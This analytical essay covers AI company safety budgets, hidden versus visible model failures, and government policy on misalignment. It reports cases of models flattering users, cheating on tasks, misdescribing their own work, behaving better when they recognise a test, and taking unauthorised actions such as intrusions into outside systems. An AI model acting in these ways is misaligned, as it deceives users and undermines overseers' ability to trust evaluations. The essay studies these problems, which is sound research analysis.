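How companies divide their computing power gives a better idea of what they are willing to fund than the papers they choose to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of this division. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI took about 12%.

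The 6% is Anthropic's estimate of its own share for one week, and it depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. Anthropic talks about safety more than most of its competitors, so its share could be higher than theirs. It expects its measurements to change if the industry agrees to slow down.

Six per cent is well below what some researchers have asked for and what one company promised. In 2024, Bengio and other researchers called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible the following year.

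That pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It applied only to computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's total had then doubled every year, the promised amount would have equalled 2.5% of the total by 2026, and OpenAI could have spread that amount over four years.

Safety research can grow quickly even if a company devotes a fixed share of its computing power to it. In an economic model of an AI company, Gan assumes that 5% of computing power initially goes to safety, 50% to making AI more capable and 45% to customers. The company's computing power doubles every six months, so the same 5% supports twice as much safety research after half a year. But capability research doubles too, and the company's models become more dangerous as they become more capable. Safety research could therefore grow quickly without catching up with the danger.

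Companies could easily spend more on AI safety than all philanthropists combined. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If only 1% of that went to safety, it would be $8 billion. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, gave the field somewhat more than $300 million in its first decade or so of grants. Both figures are rough and cover several years, but even a large error would leave company spending far higher.

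Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employed about 12% of the technical safety researchers in the 2025 count. Even if the count missed many of their staff, a large share of safety researchers seem to work outside the leading companies, with access to a small share of the computing power. A nonprofit may therefore do better with research that needs good ideas and modest models than with research that needs thousands of chips.

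None of these figures is reliable enough for the most important calculation, which is how much effort goes to each problem. Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can also make AI more capable. Learning from human feedback is an example. If we treated it as ordinary product development, Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers would fall from 80 to 49.

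### Who deserves the credit

Many of the people who do safety research at AI companies joined because they were worried about catastrophe, so the market doesn't account for all of that research. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding each of the three companies they studied. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds independent safety research, led Anthropic's first large round of investment.

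Suppose a company employs 100 safety researchers, 60 of whom took the job to prevent a catastrophe. If those 60 had gone to nonprofits instead, the company might have replaced 45 of them with people who just wanted an interesting job. Market incentives would then account for 85 of the 100 positions. But the replacements might have worked on making the product more accurate instead of looking for deception, so market incentives could account for almost none of the research on deception.

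Delaney and colleagues left employees' values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of research, and because they thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew. Their results still offer some evidence about those values, since something other than profit is probably responsible when companies publish a lot on a subject despite weak incentives. Anthropic's interpretability research and the later work on model organisms are both examples.

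Companies' incentives may also have changed. Once AI agents started misbehaving in ways that cost companies money, research on deceptive models became more commercially useful. Delaney and colleagues similarly predicted that companies would study power-seeking more if their systems became capable of it. So the recent growth in such research could reflect the safety community's influence, a normal response to failures, or both.

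Strauss and colleagues also think the safety community has influenced companies, but they regret it. They argue that both commercial incentives and an "x-risk ideology" have drawn companies towards speculative dangers in the models themselves and away from harm to current users. (X-risk is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) They attribute research on alignment and evaluation to the same worries about unlikely catastrophes. If they are right, market incentives alone would lead companies to do less of the research that the safety community values most.

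A comparison with companies that the safety community has hardly influenced would help settle this. The three companies that Delaney and colleagues chose all began with safety among their aims, so they can't provide that comparison.

The disagreement about credit goes back at least to 2022, when a reader told Shlegeris that people with no special concern about catastrophe already did most alignment research. The reader suspected that the two sides defined alignment research differently. Some people might count only research that is likely to work on superintelligent systems, but the reader doubted that anyone could tell in advance which methods would. Others might count only research by people who worry about catastrophe, so by definition those people would do all of it.

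Another reader asked for examples of good alignment research by people with other motives. The request seems fair, but researchers' motives are a poor guide to how useful their work is. An engineer who has never thought about extinction may find a method that works on much stronger systems, and a researcher who worries about it may spend years on one that doesn't.

It's hard to choose a job based on how much safety research companies do, because that amount depends partly on what job seekers decide. Someone might see that Anthropic studies deceptive models and conclude that they no longer need to work on the problem. If enough of Anthropic's researchers had reasoned this way before they applied, the company might never have studied it.

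## Does fixing visible failures also fix hidden ones?

Companies have good reasons to fix failures customers complain about. A commenter on Shlegeris's 2022 essay about takeoff speeds argued that companies will keep changing their systems "until problems stop being visible" and then lose interest. A problem can stop being visible because it is gone or because the system has become better at hiding it, and customers will be equally satisfied either way. The commenter concluded that the risk of an AI takeover would never look much more obvious than in 2022, even if AI advanced slowly.

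The commenter thought that training on human ratings (RLHF) hides problems, because people can't mark down a mistake they don't notice. Suppose a medical chatbot gives 100 wrong answers a day and users notice 60 of them. Its developer might improve its medical knowledge, so that it gives 10 wrong answers and users notice 6. Or the developer might accidentally make it more persuasive, so that it still gives 100 wrong answers but users notice only 6. Complaints fall by 90% in both cases, so a developer who only counts complaints can't tell which has happened.

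Shlegeris replied that people would notice. He said most machine-learning researchers agree that Facebook's news feed is optimized for clicks in a way people are somewhat unhappy about, and know this largely from using it. He expected wide use of chatbots to make it similarly obvious that training on human ratings produces slightly misaligned systems. Small AI catastrophes would probably also make the risk of a takeover more obvious.

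The commenter drew a different lesson from the news feed. Users disliked a feed optimized for clicks, so Facebook changed what it optimized for. Echo chambers were a more persistent problem because each user saw posts they agreed with and had no reason to complain, but other people noticed the effect and Facebook came under pressure to fix that too. The commenter was more worried about effects that nobody notices or that nobody connects to the feed. Fixing one problem can also create another that is harder to see. When Facebook promoted official accounts of events to counter misinformation, it also spread their mistakes, which were hard to spot because most official sources shared them.

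Nobody can cite an effect that no one has noticed, and the commenter accepted that there was no widely recognised example. The argument is easier to test on AI models, because researchers can compare what a model did with what it reported doing, or examine its internal workings, and find some failures that users would never notice.

The answer also depends a lot on when AI systems start to pursue aims of their own. Another commenter imagined a model that likes writing romance above all and steers its answers that way whenever it thinks it is outside training. The developer would have a commercial reason to study the cause if it had to discard 20% of the model's output and each round of retraining only replaced one quirk with another. If such behaviour appeared only in the most powerful systems, ordinary product work might teach companies very little about it. Companies already have some commercial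 reason to study such behaviour, because the agents they sell in 2026 sometimes cheat on tasks or exceed their instructions.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. Ordinary users, AI experts and former executives complained. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's early statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

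A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates and the likely cause. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions that steer the model in every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, and it finished about a day later, less than a week after the release began.

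OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to earn higher scores. The update made several changes, including adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In OpenAI's tests before the release, the automated results mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts. It later began adding such a test and committed to blocking future releases over problems of this kind, even if users liked the model.

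Shlegeris's prediction held up well here, since users noticed within days what the tests had missed. They also learned something about the model's alignment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

The cause of the failure still fits the commenter's argument, though. OpenAI rewarded the model for pleasing users, it became more flattering, and users in the trial liked it. The public noticed because the flattery was extreme. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and if it had been, perhaps nobody would have complained.

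Milder sycophancy is still common. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. They also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that the average model was about as sycophantic as the one in the experiment, and that sycophancy had not increased over time.

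They also tried a more flattering version of the chatbot, which people found less useful and less enjoyable. Existing models may therefore already give users about as much validation as they want. If so, the market discourages extreme flattery but not the amount customers like, much as the commenter would expect.

The remaining flattery did less harm in this experiment than most experts predicted. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people with opposite leanings further apart. It brought them closer together, apparently because it still gave them useful information. But the experiment involved an investment decision, which is very different from a personal relationship. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes research by Cheng and colleagues in which AI systems giving advice about personal relationships approved of users'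 actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

At least one form of sycophancy seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into a product. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. The raw models rarely dropped an answer just because the user objected, but every version with later training did so. If the user also suggested an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

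Developers can reduce sycophancy by working on it directly. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, although it was slightly more likely to be discouraging or to moralise. A developer who then made the model friendlier might bring some of the sycophancy back. Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (cited in *Pander Score*, 2026).

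### Cheating on tasks

Anyone who reads a conversation can see flattery in it, but a user may never find out that an agent cheated. One form of cheating is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It matters for hidden failures because a model that learns to cheat may also learn other bad behaviour. In Anthropic's November 2025 research, a model that learned to cheat also engaged in sabotage. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes recent evidence that reward hacking generalises widely.

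If cheating and sabotage have a common cause, removing it should eliminate both. But a developer who only penalises the cheating that testers catch may be left with the sabotage. These outcomes can be hard to tell apart because the measured rate of cheating falls in both.

A small experiment from November 2026 illustrates the difficulty. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, an extra line at the start of the instructions told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

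| Model | Cheating without the extra line | Cheating with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 87% less than the older one when the line was included, but only 40% less without it. A tester who always included the line would see only the larger drop. The 40% drop is still large and suggests that Anthropic's changes had some real effect. But most of the improvement in the labelled test did not carry over to the unlabelled one, which is probably closer to ordinary use.

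On a wider set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it seemed to lie and exaggerate about as much as Opus 5.5 did. At first peralice thought some of the recorded cases of cheating were grading errors, but a closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had described its own solutions falsely. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice called the findings "very tentative".

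### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can inflate any safety score. Suppose an old model recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. Testers would then measure a misbehaviour rate of 10%. The next table compares this model with two possible successors.

| Model | Tests it recognises | Misbehaviour when it suspects nothing | Misbehaviour that testers measure |
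|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Better-behaved successor | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Successor that is better at recognising tests | 95% | 20% | 1% |

Testers would see the same tenfold improvement in both successors, but only one of them would be any safer for users.

Models have become quite good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI was better at this than the same company's older ones.

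Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises two studies that found little effect. Sheshadri and colleagues found that only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% between how often they complied with requests when they thought someone was observing them and when they didn't. Knecht and colleagues found that models' explicit statements about being in a test had a limited effect on their behaviour.

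Other research did find an effect. Li and colleagues report that during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of cases in which it said it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that when Anthropic suppressed this awareness, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in tests that tempted it to. In peralice's experiment, the extra line had little effect on Fable 5.1 but a strong effect on Fable 5.2. The effect may therefore vary between models and be larger in some of the newest ones. If so, older studies could be a poor guide to it.

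Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, seems to act more often than its predecessors on an awareness that it is being tested. In an automated audit, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this influence a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit found clear signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse, so readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

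OpenAI has a similar difficulty. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when run without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This looks like a good example of a company fixing a failure after the public found out about it.

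But GPT-6 Astra also mentioned the possibility of a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The company expanded this warning six days after publication.

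The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of recognising tests. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that the model did about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The omissions are fairly well hidden, because a user who reads only the report has no reason to suspect them.

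Even people with the same evidence can disagree about what improved a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

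### Companies that look for hidden failures

If the commenter is right, companies have no incentive to remove failures that customers can't see. Some companies look for such failures anyway. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed.

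Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The fourth dated from January 2026, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly seven months, even though Anthropic had a complete record of it. Still, Anthropic published the incidents, although no customer could have complained about any of them.

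Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty created by the recent incidents. An optimist can fairly point out that a company interested only in appearances would not have done this.

Companies also examine the inside of models. When Claude Mythos 5 did something reckless to achieve a user's goal, Anthropic found internal signs that the model recognised it was breaking the rules. It also found that the model didn't always say so when it knew it was being tested. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists later tests, including ones involving honesty, impossible tasks and attempts to leave a restricted environment. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of the company, tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low.

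Some hidden failures have become less common. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to fail to mention flaws in code. Users often can't see such flaws, so this improvement goes beyond fixing what they had complained about. But bad code eventually harms customers, which gives companies a commercial reason to work on this problem that they may lack for others. Some fixes also generalise beyond the tests used to develop them, as the AI agents' best methods for the ten measurable faults did.

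It isn't clear how much of this work the market would produce without employees who worry about catastrophe. Publishing the results can also help by keeping a problem "legible", Wei Dai's term for problems that leaders recognise as unsolved. A company that admits its tests may be unreliable gives its executives a reason not to rely on them.

### Results that would favour each side

The share of companies' safety work that is relevant to preventing catastrophe depends largely on whether fixing visible failures also fixes hidden ones. If it does, even ordinary work on making agents reliable is relevant.

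A good experiment would train a model to stop one visible failure, such as cheating on programming tasks. Researchers not involved in the training would then look for related failures in different settings, using tasks the model could not tell apart from ordinary work. The results would support Shlegeris's side if the hidden failures fell about as much as the visible one, and if this continued in more capable models. They would support the commenter's side if the visible failure disappeared while the hidden ones stayed the same or increased.

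Comparisons like peralice's would also help if researchers repeated them on many tasks with each new model. The extra line reduced cheating by 4 percentage points in Fable 5.1 and by 27 points in Fable 5.2. If the reduction keeps growing, companies are increasingly teaching models how to behave in tests. If cheating falls close to zero with and without the line, the models have probably improved, although they might also have learned to suspect a test even when nobody mentions one.

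Records of real use can help check that last possibility, because a model that treats everything as a test will behave well for its users too. A search like Anthropic's, but of ordinary customers' sessions, would be reassuring if it kept finding nothing new, and worrying if it kept finding serious failures from months earlier. Outsiders would need the company's permission to run this search, but they can build new tests without permission. Companies will continue to need new tests, because a developer who trains a model to pass a test can no longer rely on that test to find what the training missed.

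## How much of governments' attention goes to misalignment?

Governments could do much of the safety work that companies leave undone, because they can fund research that no customer would buy and legally require AI companies to hand over records. But misalignment competes for their attention with misuse, such as AI-assisted hacking, and with the wish to stay ahead of other countries.

Budgets and penalties are better evidence of governments' attention to misalignment than speeches are. Speeches make that attention look larger than it is, since a minister can call for human control of AI without spending anything.

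### Research money

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, not on bias or freedom of speech. Despite this emphasis on misuse, five months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports initial funding of about $20 million. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under‑resourced challenges of our time", according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

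By February 2026 the fund had more than £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, which works out at about £450,000 each. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes two aims: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and designing systems that don't attempt them. The first aim belongs to AI control, which had very few specialists in the 2025 workforce count, so at least part of the fund goes to research that few others pay for.

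British taxpayers provide only some of the £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and charitable funders such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Buck Shlegeris and Yoshua Bengio sit on the advisory board of the £27 million fund. The fund doesn't show that governments will deal with alignment on their own, because it is partly the safety community's own work.

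The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. In the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress wrote that NIST had received $1.85 billion the year before, of which $55 million was for AI and $10 million for the centre. The centre therefore received about half of one per cent of NIST's funding.

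NIST (2026) planned to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. Its stated reasons were faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make the centre permanent by law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. FedScoop also reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told him in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". Neither man was talking specifically about misalignment, and the centre's budget covers all its work on testing and standards.

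These are small sums for governments. Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety averaged roughly $30 million a year over their first decade. The American centre would get about as much in 2027 if Congress agreed, and the whole first round of the Alignment Project is about $36 million. Neither budget would pay for anything near the huge increase in safety work that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined.

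The White House has also asked for alignment research, though in other terms. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. But the plan as a whole had other aims. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science programme describes the plan as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security.

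### Duties on developers

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale ones that could affect society as a whole. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, and the code lists misalignment as a possible cause.

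The provider estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, judges whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards until it is. This goes further than requiring a report, because a provider that finds an unacceptable risk has to reduce it. But the provider decides what is acceptable, so a company that sincerely thinks a 1% chance of losing control is tolerable will stop adding safeguards earlier than one that doesn't.

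The European Commission calls the code a voluntary tool, but the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that it is one way of meeting obligations that bind these providers anyway. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in other ways that it meets those obligations. The Act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

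In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, in some cases until December 2027. The proposal didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and which the Act let the Commission enforce from August 2026.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, deals with misalignment fairly directly. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer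 or user".

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, what they have found about the risks of using their models internally, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. This duty covers models that customers can't influence. Staff who work on these risks may also report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

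The law is much weaker on what counts as an incident. A developer must report a loss of control within 15 days if it kills or injures someone, and must report any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment, copies files from another company's computers and does $2 million of damage, far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, without hurting anyone. The developer would have to report this only if three conditions were met, each of which its lawyers could dispute: the agent deceived the developer to get around its controls, it did so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

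The penalty is also small, since the attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation. That is unlikely to change the plans of a developer with $20 billion in revenue, which could be fined up to $600 million under the European rules. The California law probably has more influence through publicity, because it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and makes a company's own promises legally binding. The company may weaken those promises, but it has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

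In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this light approach. They argue that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime, while companies design their own precautions and public bodies check what the companies tell them. Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs better testing by outsiders, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The public will have to wait for much of the evidence, because the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027.

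New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The act now closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. That office may matter more than the original text, since it could tighten the duties without another vote.

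Negotiations mostly made the RAISE Act milder. Earlier versions had fines starting at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The December 2025 deal cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The March amendment then reduced the number of companies with the heaviest duties by using revenue instead of computing power to define them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

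China's binding rules are mostly about what AI systems tell the public. Its measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and make providers responsible for the content. Chinese cybersecurity authorities made preventing loss of control over AI a guiding principle in version 2.0 of their *AI Safety Governance Framework*, released in September 2025. But the framework is guidance, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law. Chinese companies therefore have a much more pressing reason to keep their chatbots from offending the authorities than to work on systems that might someday resist correction.

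### Promises without penalties

The United States has no federal law of this kind. President Trump opposes one and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). Members of Congress have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Federal law can override SB 53, so an act of Congress could remove the strongest American rules on loss of control.

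The administration has relied on agreements with companies instead. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026). The order was far from the administration's earlier emphasis on removing barriers, and *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats it as a sharp change of policy.

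The order is mainly about hacking. Its first deadlines, 30 days after it was signed, were for protecting national security and military computer systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Officials finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. People outside the government and the companies therefore couldn't tell whether the tests covered misalignment.

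Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The companies promised to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, keep them from hacking into computer systems, accept outside evaluation and have an independent board committee review progress. Few federal documents have committed companies to anything so close to alignment. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out that the commitments are voluntary. Duball found no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding".

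Trump's own explanation was about misuse. He expected people to use the models for good, and said that "when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do this. Law enforcement can arrest a hacker who uses a model, but when the problem is a misaligned model, there is nobody to arrest unless its developer broke a law.

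The centre that tests models for the government may also be becoming less independent of the White House. PBS News reported in November that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. It is harder for testers to report problems with an American model to people who are eager for American models to succeed.

| Government | What it requires on misalignment | What it funds or requests | Main emphasis |
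|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Little; the institute tests models by agreement | Over £27 million for alignment research, partly from companies and charities | Security |
| United States (federal) | Nothing by law | About $11 million for the testing centre, $28 million planned for 2027; voluntary testing; the September accord | Cybersecurity and leadership in AI |
| European Union | Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks | A voluntary code that includes loss of control | Safety and fundamental rights |
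| California | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers models evading control | Reports on internal use, normally every three months | Transparency about catastrophic risk |
| New York | Similar duties from January 2027 | A new office to write rules | Transparency about catastrophic risk |
| China | Little; binding rules mainly cover content | Guidance that includes loss of control | Content and social order |

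### Competition with China and with Anthropic

The same administration that signed the accord describes AI as a contest. Its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order left the legal definition unchanged for now, but it removed a useful distinction, because the safety community had used "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, the kind it most fears losing control of.

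The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how competition can make a developer's restrictions a liability. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

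In August, a federal court in California had reached a different conclusion about a parallel designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The two designations rest on different laws, so the August ruling didn't settle the appeal. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

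The dispute is about how Claude may be used, and neither side says the model is misaligned. It still matters for alignment, because a developer that discovers a dangerous tendency in a model needs to be able to change it. If that ability counts against a supplier, a military customer may prefer a model that its developer can no longer change. The Pentagon's worry is also reasonable, since no army wants a contractor to be able to alter its equipment during a war. The underlying disagreement is over whose intentions an aligned system should follow, and the Pentagon thinks it should follow the government's.

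Rivalry with China drew a more united response. On 8 September, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

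Distillation has some bearing on safety, because a company that copies a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards, and a smaller American lead leaves American developers less time for testing. But officials working to protect that lead are not checking whether the leading model is under control. The advisory also makes cooperation harder, because each government would have to trust the other's companies to keep to a common limit on development.

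### The politics of late 2026

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Voters can see these harms and are angry about them, so the new Congress could pass a lot of AI legislation that does nothing about misalignment.

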